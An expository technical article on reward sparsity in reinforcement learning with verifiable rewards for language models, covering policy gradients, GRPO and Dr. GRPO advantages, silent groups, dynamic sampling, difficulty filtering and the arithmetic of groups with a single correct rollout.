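# Reward sparsity in reinforcement learning for language models: what happens when correct samples are rare

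## How language models learn from answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial, guided by a numerical reward. Rewards are sparse when they are almost always zero, so most attempts reveal nothing about what would have worked. Developers of large language models now face this problem on a large scale because they train these models on mathematics problems, programming tasks and other work where a computer can check the final answer. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. If the model almost never solves a problem, training has almost no right answers to reinforce.

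A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to these probabilities, which are determined by billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first set the parameters by pretraining the model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning then starts from the pretrained parameters.

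### The training loop

The usual name for training on checkable answers is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many algorithms go under it, and Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce them to one recipe: sample prompts, sample answers, label the answers, and fine-tune on the labels. In more detail, a training step runs like this:

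1. The training program picks a prompt, say a competition problem whose answer is 117.
2. The model writes G complete answers to it, reasoning included. Each one is a rollout, and together they form a group. They differ because the model draws its tokens at random. Groups of 8 or 16 are common.
3. A verifier marks each rollout 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). For mathematics it may compare the final answer with the known one; for code it may run tests.
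4. A formula turns the marks into advantages, one number per rollout: positive to reinforce it, negative to suppress it.
5. The optimizer shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that the advantages dictate, and the loop starts again with the changed model.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the rollouts in a prompt's group as measurements of the model's current uncertainty on that prompt. In the usual setup, the verifier checks only the final result, and nothing in the loop checks the reasoning behind it.

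### From marks to a change in the parameters

The aim of training is the highest expected reward, meaning the average mark over all the rollouts that the model might write. With marks of 0 and 1, the expected reward on a prompt is simply the probability that a rollout passes. This is the pass rate, p:

p = Σ π(y | x) R(y)

Here x is the prompt, y a rollout, π(y | x) the probability that the current model writes y, and R(y) its mark. The sum runs over every possible text. To raise p, the optimizer needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which p grows fastest. Nobody can differentiate a test suite, and nobody can sum over every possible text, but a small identity from calculus gets round both obstacles. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π / π,

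∇p = Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇ log π(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over rollouts that the model writes, so we can estimate it from a handful of samples. The score of a rollout, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction that makes that rollout more likely. The formula multiplies each rollout's score by its reward and averages the results. This average is called the policy gradient, where the policy is whatever chooses the actions, in this case the model.

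In this plain form failures contribute nothing, because their scores get multiplied by zero. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline b from every reward. A pass then counts as 1 − b and a failure as −b. One might expect this to distort the gradient, and Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the short proof that it does not. The extra term has the average value

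b Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are. Single estimates do change, however, and with a well-chosen baseline they scatter less around the true gradient. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, for instance, a baseline of 0.9 leaves a pass with a mild +0.1 and gives the unusual failure −0.9.

The proof requires that b not depend on the rollout whose reward it adjusts. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) meets this condition with a leave-one-out average, which is the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. Using the average of the whole group instead only rescales the step size, even though that average includes the rollout's own reward. Bay and Yearick show that the result is the same as with the leave-one-out average, multiplied by the constant (G − 1)/G.

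The most widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the group average as its baseline and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean mark in the group and σ the standard deviation. If k of the G rollouts pass, then μ = k/G and σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

In a group of eight rollouts with four passes, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each failure gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Averaged over the eight rollouts, the update is half the difference between the average passing score and the average failing score. Anything all eight rollouts share, such as the same opening sentence, cancels, so the update favours the features that distinguish the passes from the failures. If all eight had received the same reward, every advantage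 would be zero and the group would have no effect on the parameters through the reward. Dividing by σ, unlike subtracting μ, changes the relative weight of prompts of different difficulty.

GRPO has two further ingredients, both of which limit how far the model moves. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set range in one update. The KL penalty works over the whole of training. It charges the model for drifting away from a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. In the form that Ahmadian and colleagues use, the penalized reward is

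R(y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

and the average of that logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss rather than in the reward, to similar effect. Ahmadian and colleagues work with a learned reward model that imitates human preferences, and they call the penalty crucial there, because without it the text loses coherence.

Learning to pass also incurs a larger penalty on prompts where success is rare. If the reference model has pass rate p on a prompt, a trained model that passes every time must diverge from it by at least ln(1/p), which is 0.7 for p = 0.5 and 6.9 for p = 0.001. With β = 0.04, the minimum penalties are 0.03 and 0.28, against a maximum reward of 1, so at that setting the penalty discourages learning a rare success but does not rule it out.

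### One mark for thousands of tokens

The reward in RLVR is sparse because it arrives only at the end of a rollout and, on hard prompts, is rarely above zero. A dense reward gives partial credit or feedback along the way. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a single problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training and 10.2% after training with the sparse reward. After training with a dense reward, for which another language model gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, it solved the problem in 92.2% of attempts.

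The researchers knew the solution when they chose those five results, but nobody has the solutions to a large and varied set of problems. A model can also accumulate partial credit without solving the problem. After Clay and colleagues trained the model to avoid the right answer, the dense reward climbed to about 0.6 while the share of correct answers stayed at zero.

Even when a rollout receives a sparse reward, the reward doesn't identify which part of the rollout led to it. This is the credit assignment problem. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its score is the sum of the token scores, and the same advantage multiplies each of them. If a rollout makes a sign error, corrects it, and reaches the right answer, the error gets the same +1 as the correction. Similarly, every token in a sound derivation gets −1 if a slip in the last line makes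 the answer wrong.

How crude this is depends on the length of the rollout. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, Zhang (2026) gives lengths of around 500 tokens for school arithmetic and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Rollouts from agents, models that act over many turns with tools such as a browser or a code editor, routinely exceed 100,000 tokens. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task and received a single verdict at the end.

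Training can still work under these conditions because the updates average out over many rollouts. A harmful step appears more often in failures than in passes, so its net update is negative, while the updates to irrelevant tokens roughly cancel. The steps that matter may be few. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Given the same preceding text, the trained model preferred a different next token at only about 1–4% of positions, and its choice was nearly always among the original model's top five. They also report that swapping in the trained model's token at just those positions reproduces its accuracy exactly, but this is true almost by construction, since the output is then the trained model's own. The more informative finding is that the preferred token changes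 at so few positions even though GRPO spreads its update over every token of a rollout.

Supervised fine-tuning, the other common way to adapt a pretrained model, does not face this difficulty. The developer supplies a finished answer, and training raises the probability of each token in it given the tokens before it. Davis and Recht point out that this update is the score of the example, and that reinforcement learning uses the same expression, multiplied by a weight and applied to text that the model wrote itself. A worked solution provides thousands of target tokens even for a problem that the model would never solve alone, whereas a pass/fail mark carries at most one bit of information per rollout and is always 0 on such a problem.

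### Sparse reward before language models

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the policy gradient for small neural networks under the name REINFORCE and proved that the average update points in a direction that increases expected reward, with or without a baseline. The paper also gives an episodic version, in which the network acts for several time steps and receives one reward at the end. If each token is treated as a time step, this is essentially the update used in RLVR. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same comparison and lists token-level credit assignment among the open problems.

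For a long time, the difficulty was getting any reward at all. Researchers typically started from a network with random parameters, which had to find its first success by chance. A toy task in *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) shows how quickly this becomes impractical as the task grows. An agent starts with a row of k zeros and must flip bits, one at a time, until the row matches a random target. With k = 16, there are 65,536 possible targets.

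Robots face the same difficulty. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a robotic arm to push, slide and pick up objects with a reward that recorded only whether the task was complete. If the arm misses its goal, every time step of the attempt gets the same reward, which gives little guidance on what to change. They therefore recomputed the rewards of a failed attempt as if a goal the arm did reach had been the intended one. The older remedy was to shape the reward by hand, for example by rewarding the arm for getting closer to the target. *Hindsight Experience Replay* aims to avoid that work, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) adds that a shaped reward may lead a robot to behave worse.

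The programs that mastered Go and StarCraft in the 2010s got around the problem of scarce wins by learning first from records of human play and then from matches against versions of themselves. Their games were also short by present standards, at 250 to 3,000 actions according to Clay and colleagues.

Reinforcement learning looked especially hard to apply to language, because a network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens writes a given ten-token sentence with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Several earlier studies had found that REINFORCE fails on text, and Ahmadian and colleagues trace those failures to random or weak starting points. A pretrained model puts nearly all the probability at each position on a few plausible tokens, so there are far fewer likely sequences to search. In their experiments, simple REINFORCE variants outperformed PPO, a more complex algorithm designed to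 reduce noise. These results show that REINFORCE can work on language, but they don't test rare rewards, because the reward model gave every answer a graded score.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the better-known example of training with pass/fail rewards. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained it by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning, and rewarding correct final answers and the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting figure is also important because it means roughly one attempt in six was already right before any reinforcement learning.

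The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Davis and Recht write of the case where neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers: "No sophisticated implementation of policy gradient can circumvent this constraint." Clay and colleagues tested the point by training models to produce a specific film quotation, with a sparse reward for getting it right. In some runs, they first used supervised fine-tuning to raise the pass rate.

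| Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned first | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned first | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Model size does not explain the pattern, since the largest model learned nothing until fine-tuning gave it some correct samples to learn from, and the smallest learned well once it had some. No single starting pass rate separates success from failure either. A starting rate of 3.5% was enough for the quotation, while the pass rate on the AIME problem rose only from 3.9% to 10.2%.

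## How often a hard prompt yields a correct sample

On a hard prompt, nothing can happen until the model writes a correct rollout. How long that takes depends on the pass rate p and the group size G. The rollouts in a group are independent draws, so each fails with probability 1 − p and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of at least one pass is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate p | At least one pass, G = 8 | At least one pass, G = 64 | Average wait for the first pass |
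| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | almost 100% | 2 rollouts |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 99.9% | 10 rollouts |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47.4% | 100 rollouts |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1,000 rollouts |

The model writes one rollout, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the wait starts again, so the average number of rollouts up to the first success, W, satisfies W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. Individual waits vary a lot. At p = 0.01 the average is 100 rollouts, but there is still a 5% chance of no success after 300. Training usually visits a prompt once per epoch, so with G = 8 a prompt with p = 0.01 needs about 13 epochs, on average, to produce a group that contains a success, unless training on other prompts raises its pass rate.

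If each sample has a small probability p of being correct, the chance of getting at least one correct sample out of G is about Gp. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the rule of thumb that training stalls when Gp is far below 1 on most prompts, in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*.

### Silent groups

GRPO also needs at least one failure, since a group with identical rewards leaves the parameters where they were. Such a silent group arises when all G rollouts pass or all G fail, so its probability is

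p^G + (1 − p)^G

With G = 8 samples per prompt, the probability that all samples receive the same reward, and so give no learning signal, is 0.8% at a pass rate of p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.01. The formula is symmetric, so this happens as often at a pass rate of 0.9 as at 0.1. The wasted computation is the same at both rates, but the model still has most of the problem to learn only at 0.1.

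The average pass rate of a dataset is a poor guide to how many of its groups will be silent. Take a dataset in which the model always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest. Its average pass rate is 0.5, for which the formula gives 0.8%, yet every group is silent. This is an extreme case of a general rule. The second derivative of the silent-group probability with respect to p is

G(G − 1) [p^(G−2) + (1 − p)^(G−2)]

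which is never negative, so the curve is convex, like a bowl with its lowest point at p = 0.5. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The silent-group rate of a mixed dataset is thus at least the rate one would compute from its mean pass rate, and the two are equal only if all prompts are equally hard.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* and measure the gap with the model Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The mean pass rate was 0.325, which predicts that 56% of groups of two will be unanimous, with both samples right or both wrong. They report 90%, which is probably too high. They put 57.5% of prompts at a pass rate of 0 and 22.5% at 1. If the remaining 20% are at exactly 0.5, as they would be with two rollouts per prompt, the reported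 mean and the 90% both follow. In that case, each of those remaining prompts had one right and one wrong rollout, so 80% of groups were unanimous, still far above the prediction.

In a training run with groups of four, all four samples failed in 54.75% of the 800 logged groups and all four passed in 14.5%. These counts do not depend on estimated pass rates. In total, 69% of the groups gave no learning signal, compared with the 32% predicted if every prompt had a pass rate of 0.25. Over seven runs, training with groups of four raised test accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%. Training with groups of eight raised it to 81.7% in the same number of steps, though with twice as many rollouts per step.

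### What zero passes out of eight can establish

Nobody observes p directly. A trainer who sees eight failures may conclude that a prompt is beyond the model, but eight failures are weak evidence. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which eight straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^8 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

If a model fails a prompt in all 8 independent samples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 0.31, so a prompt that the model solves almost one time in three can look impossible. The limit falls to 0.046 after 64 failures without a success, and is about 3/n after n such failures when n is large.

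The same caution applies to prompts that a model seems to have mastered. In *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Kong, Guo and colleagues describe a problem that their model solved in every rollout the last time it came up in training, but in only 69% of 32 further attempts.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied how far this uncertainty affects the labels researchers put on prompts. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on 1,023 competition problems. Under the labelling rule they examined, 218 prompts counted as yielding no reward in training, but the model solved 116 of these at least once in a later evaluation with 128 rollouts per prompt.

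Chakma and colleagues also estimated how well two evaluations of the same unchanged model would agree on which prompts have a pass rate of 0.1 or less. They measured agreement as the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in either, and estimated it at 0.63 with 8 rollouts per prompt and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.8 takes about 40 rollouts, and reaching 0.9 takes a projected 242. These figures depend on how many prompts lie near the threshold, so they would differ for another model or dataset. To test the method, they fixed two predictions in advance, and both were close to the measured values. They predicted 0.81 for 40 rollouts and measured 0.85, and they predicted 0.84 for 64 rollouts and measured 0.87.

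### Measured pass rates

The largest public measurement covers Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 textbook and competition problems with the results of 64 rollouts each from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. From these results, Bay and Yearick computed how often a group would be silent at each size:

| Group size G | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

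Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded rollouts gave 43%, so the formula fits well. Returns diminish quickly as groups grow, since going from 8 to 64 takes eight times as many rollouts and still leaves 17% of groups silent. Llama-3.1-8B never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. Bay and Yearick treat these 11.2% as silent at any group size, but 64 failures are compatible with a pass rate of up to 4.6%, so some of these problems would yield a mixed group with enough rollouts.

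Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) report in *GHPO* that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 52% of the roughly 900,000 competition-level problems in NuminaMath-1.5. They infer that over half the dataset would probably give no useful gradient. This inference is sound only if the model attempted each problem many times. If it attempted each problem once, many of the failed problems could have pass rates of 0.2 or 0.5, which would make them good training material.

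The measurement closest to the question is the share of prompts that never yield a correct rollout in an entire training run. Liao and colleagues tracked it for three models on a set of mathematics prompts that they had not filtered by pass rate:

| Model | Unsolved by the original model | Never solved during GRPO training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 56.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.8% | 10.3% |
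| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 21.8% | 1.3% |

Their runs drew 128 prompts per step for 500 steps from a set of 15,000, so each prompt came up about four times, and "never" means no pass in about 34 rollouts (about half that for Qwen3-4B). On the same prompts, Llama got no signal from two-fifths of the training set, while Qwen3 got a signal from almost all of it, so hardness depends on the model as well as the prompt. The drop from the first column to the second indicates that many prompts without a success at the start yield one later, partly because the model improves and perhaps partly because it gets more tries.

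### Why the gradient is small even with unlimited rollouts

Suppose a trainer could afford so many rollouts that no group was ever silent. Hard prompts would still have little influence on the model. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any prompt x, with rewards between −1 and 1,

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L γ(x) · STD(x)^(2/3)

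Here V(x) is the expected reward (in RLVR, the pass rate), STD(x) is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's rollouts, and L is the length of a rollout in tokens. γ(x) is the greatest sensitivity of the raw outputs that the model converts into token probabilities to a change in its parameters. If the standard deviation is near zero, so is the expected gradient, however far the expected reward is from its maximum. For example, at a pass rate of 0.001 almost every rollout fails, but the standard deviation is only √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 0.03.

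A short argument shows where the bound comes from:

1. Subtract V(x) from the reward as a baseline, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The gradient is now the average of (R − V) times the score.
2. Models convert raw outputs into probabilities with a function called softmax, which keeps the score of a single token no longer than √2 γ. The score of a whole rollout is then at most √2 Lγ.
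3. The average size of R − V is at most the standard deviation.

Multiplying the two limits gives √2 Lγ · STD, which is tighter than the published bound. When nearly every rollout gets the same reward, R − V is close to zero for nearly all of them, and the exceptions are too rare to make up for it.

With pass/fail marks, the same calculation gives the gradient exactly:

∇p = p(1 − p) (average passing score − average failing score)

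The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001, a ratio of about 250. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) show in *Goldilocks RL* that, for large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the factor to √(p(1 − p)), which reduces the ratio to about 16. The gradient still vanishes as p approaches zero.

Adam, the usual optimizer, does not make up for a hard prompt's small gradient, because it rescales the combined gradient of a whole batch, and the hard prompt still contributes little next to the others. Razin and colleagues used Adam throughout, and in three of their seven text-generation datasets, a considerable number of inputs had low rewards that barely varied between samples. Reinforcement learning hardly improved those rewards. A higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for randomness were not enough to fix this. The models,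 GPT-2 and T5, are small by present standards, but the theorem does not depend on size. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because it does not multiply the score of a correct answer by the probability that the model would write it.

Even a small gradient can raise p. On a hard prompt, this increases the factor p(1 − p), so progress can speed up once it begins. This may help explain the steepest gains in Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiment.

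### Dynamic sampling

When a prompt's rollouts all pass or all fail, the group provides no training signal. The most direct response is to discard such groups and draw replacements. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularized this as dynamic sampling. It samples 16 rollouts per prompt and keeps drawing new prompts until it has a full batch of 512 with mixed results, then updates the model. Without this filtering, the number of useful prompts varies from step to step and shrinks as the model masters more of the dataset.

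The ByteDance team introduced dynamic sampling mainly because mastered prompts shrink the effective batch, and less because hard prompts do. It was the last of several changes to GRPO, and Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 42 to 50 when the team added it. They tested the changes in only one order, so the eight-point gain may not carry over to other combinations.

Dynamic sampling requires extra generation. If a share s of groups is silent, the program must sample 1/(1 − s) groups for each one it keeps. That is 1.8 groups at the Big-Math rate of 44%, and more than three at the 69% rate in Nie and colleagues' run. The number grows as training proceeds and more prompts become easy. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that dynamic sampling improved the hardest quarter fastest but required 3.5 times as much sampling.

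Reports disagree on whether dynamic sampling slows training. According to *DAPO*, total time hardly changes, because the model needs fewer steps and each step has to wait for its longest rollouts anyway. Kong and colleagues compared dynamic sampling with their own method, which tracks each problem's history and picks problems near the model's current level. They found dynamic sampling 2.33 times slower than their method, which took about as long as random sampling. They limited rollouts to 4,096 tokens, while the limit in *DAPO* was 20,480, which may explain part of the difference. After 110 steps, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 44.1% with random sampling, 45.5% with dynamic sampling and 45.9% with Kong and colleagues' method.

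Critics object that dynamic sampling neglects hard prompts, but it does so no more than plain GRPO. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, a prompt with a low pass rate is nearly always discarded, so training concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty. At p = 0.01 and G = 8, dynamic sampling discards 92% of the groups. Those groups would have contributed nothing under plain GRPO either, so the remaining groups have the same mix of difficulties as the ones that drive plain GRPO, and dynamic sampling provides more of them per update. Correcting the neglect of hard prompts takes more rollouts for those prompts or some other source of signal, such as hints.

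### Filtering by difficulty before training

Difficulty filtering selects prompts before reinforcement learning starts. The trainer samples a few rollouts per prompt from the initial model and keeps the prompts whose measured pass rate falls within a chosen band. This takes one round of sampling and reduces waste during training. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which studies agents whose long rollouts take up most of the training compute, supports a band around the middle of the range. It shows that a pass rate of 50% maximizes the share of groups that contain both correct and incorrect rollouts.

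Recent technical reports differ in where they set the limits:

- *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes five rollouts per problem and a band from just above 0 to 0.8, with an upper limit of 0.4 for some instructions. Its developers chose this over dynamic sampling to avoid the extra generation during training.
- The developers behind *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) used eight rollouts, ranked examples by how close their pass rate was to the middle, and then applied dynamic sampling as well.
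- For questions that require web searches, where rollouts are expensive, *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) replaces them with 32 answers from a strong model's own knowledge and keeps questions with a pass rate below 30%. This removes easy questions but not impossible ones.

A filter with few rollouts discards many prompts that the model can sometimes solve. If the rule is at least one pass in five, a prompt with p = 0.1 fails 59% of the time and one with p = 0.01 fails 95% of the time. A prompt removed before training is never tried again, whereas dynamic sampling retries a discarded prompt at its next visit, when the model may be better. In the runs of Liao and colleagues, dropping every prompt that the original Qwen3 model had left unsolved would have removed over a fifth of the training set. Nearly all of those prompts yielded a correct rollout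 during training.

It is less clear how much this lowers final accuracy. Chakma and colleagues compared a filter that removed 5.0% of the usable training signal with one that removed 27.6%. The trained models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, but the experiment was too small to detect differences of that size reliably.

*QUBRIC* (2026) compares pass-rate bands for a 32-billion-parameter model, though its rewards come from grading rubrics rather than checkable answers. The 20–50% band had 8,000 examples and gave the best results on both parts of ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests. The 10–30% band had only 3,500 examples and did worst on ArenaHard, while the 40–60% band did best on a legal benchmark. Because the hardest band was also less than half the size of the others, the comparison cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of less data.

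### Predicting which prompts will be useful

Both methods use rollouts to find out which prompts are worth sampling. Mahrooghi and colleagues try to avoid this with a second, smaller model, the Selector, which predicts the standard deviation of a question's rewards before the main model attempts it. For each choice, the Selector scores eight candidate questions. The trainer takes the one with the highest prediction 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The Selector then trains on the rollout results, so that its predictions adjust as the main model improves.

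They tested five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on OpenMathReasoning, which has over 3 million problems, and gave the Selector one of the eight processors to keep the hardware equal. All five reached higher final accuracy than with plain GRPO, for example 52.6% against 48.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and matched GRPO's final accuracy in 28–64% fewer steps. On a pool of about 50,000 problems, where each problem comes up more often, a method that uses stored pass rates from earlier in training did better for Qwen2.5-7B, at 38.9% against 36.0%. All the tests were in mathematics.

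Predicting the spread of rewards worked better than predicting pass rates and targeting 0.5. The pass-rate method kept the average reward closer to one half but produced more silent groups, because a mix of very easy and very hard questions can also average one half. Even an accurate Selector gives the hardest prompts low scores as long as their pass rate stays near zero, so they reach the main model mostly through the random picks.

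## The update when only one or two samples are right

When a group from a hard prompt contains a correct rollout, it usually contains only one. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives the probability of exactly one pass as Gp(1 − p)^(G−1), where G is the number of rollouts in the group and p is the probability that each one passes. For G = 8 and p = 0.01 this is 7.5%, while the probability of at least one pass is 7.7%, so 97% of groups with a pass have exactly one. Even at p = 0.1 the share is 67%. The model therefore learns from hard prompts mostly through groups with a single success.

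### A contrast between passes and failures

Take a group of G rollouts of which k pass, where k is neither 0 nor G. Let S₊ be the mean score of the passing rollouts and S₋ the mean score of the failing ones. GRPO gives each pass the advantage (1 − k/G)/σ, which equals (G − k)/(Gσ), and gives each failure −k/(Gσ). The scores of the passes add up to kS₊ and those of the failures to (G − k)S₋. Averaging advantage times score over the group gives

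(1/G) [kS₊ (G − k)/(Gσ) − (G − k)S₋ k/(Gσ)] = [k(G − k)/(G²σ)] (S₊ − S₋)

Since σ² = k(G − k)/G², this simplifies to

update = σ (S₊ − S₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, it is exact for any group size if the marks are 0 or 1 and the rollouts come from the current model. The update is σ times the difference S₊ − S₋, which gives its direction. It is proportional to σ even though the advantage formula divides by σ, because without that division it would be proportional to σ².

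For a group of eight, the numbers are:

| Passes k | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Multiplier σ | σ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

When one rollout in a group of eight passes, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8. The pass gets an advantage of (7/8)/(√7/8) = √7, or about 2.65, and each failure gets −1/√7, or about −0.38. The seven failures' advantages add up to the same size as the pass's, with the opposite sign. In a group of 64, the advantage of a lone pass rises to √63, or about 7.9, but the update averages over 64 rollouts instead of eight, so the pass's weight in the update falls from about 0.33 to 0.12.

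### What a single text contributes

In a group with one pass, S₋ is an average over seven texts, and their individual quirks partly cancel. S₊ is the score of a single text, so the part of the update that reinforces correct behavior comes entirely from that text, including its layout, variable names and any wrong turns before the answer. Only the features it shares with the failures cancel.

Suppose that one rollout in five uses a notation that has nothing to do with correctness. The single passing rollout uses it with probability 0.2. If it does, the notation is about 0.8 more frequent among the passes than among the failures, and the update pushes it up by roughly 0.33 × 0.8 = 0.26. If it does not, the update pushes the notation down by roughly 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.07. These changes average to zero over many groups, since 0.2 × 0.26 is about 0.8 × 0.07. But with eight rollouts at p = 0.01, only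 about one visit in 13 to a prompt produces a group with a pass, so the changes may never average out for that prompt.

A second passing sample helps a good deal. The habit then appears in both passing samples only 4% of the time, and a feature that appears in just one of them gets half the push from the passing side. But at p = 0.01, only about one group in 380 has two passing samples.

### Leaving out the division

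Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") is a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by σ. (It also drops GRPO's adjustment for rollout length, which does not matter here.) In a group of eight with one pass, the pass gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, and the update is σ² (S₊ − S₋). This has the same direction as the GRPO update, but the multiplier for a group with one pass is only 44% as large as for an evenly split group, compared with two-thirds as large under GRPO.

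The two rules also climb different objectives. Recall that ∇p = p(1 − p)(mean passing score − mean failing score). In large groups σ² approaches p(1 − p), so Dr. GRPO's update approaches ∇p, the gradient of the pass rate itself. GRPO's update approaches

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, identify the function that has this gradient. By the chain rule, the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is

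2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

so GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p, averaged over prompts. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt every time, but they value partial progress differently. Raising a pass rate from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.020 to the arcsine objective, and raising one from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.083, about four times as much. For the plain pass rate, both gains count as 0.01.

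GRPO weights a small gain in a prompt's pass rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 at p = 0.5, 4.6 at p = 0.05 and 10 at p = 0.01. It is also 4.6 at p = 0.95, so nearly mastered prompts get as much extra weight as nearly hopeless ones. "Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" calls this a difficulty bias, and its variant, Dr. GRPO, removes it by not dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Someone who wants the highest average pass rate has reason to call the weighting a bias, but someone who wants progress on hard prompts may welcome the extra weight on those prompts, though not on the easy ones.

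Bay and Yearick used Big-Math's recorded pass rates to calculate how GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards changes each prompt's share of the total gradient. They assumed that this share is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO and to p(1 − p) for Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. Prompts with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 account for 13.9% of the gradient under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. Prompts with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6 account for 22.8% under Dr. GRPO and 17.5% under GRPO.

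These percentages describe very large groups. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, the share of the extreme prompts rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. The rise was small because GRPO estimates the pass rate only from k, and the smallest nonzero value of k/G is 1/8. A lone pass gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the true pass rate is 0.1 or 0.0001. If the formula used a true pass rate of 0.01 instead, the pass would get 9.9. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a more general finding that comparing rollouts within a group underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones.

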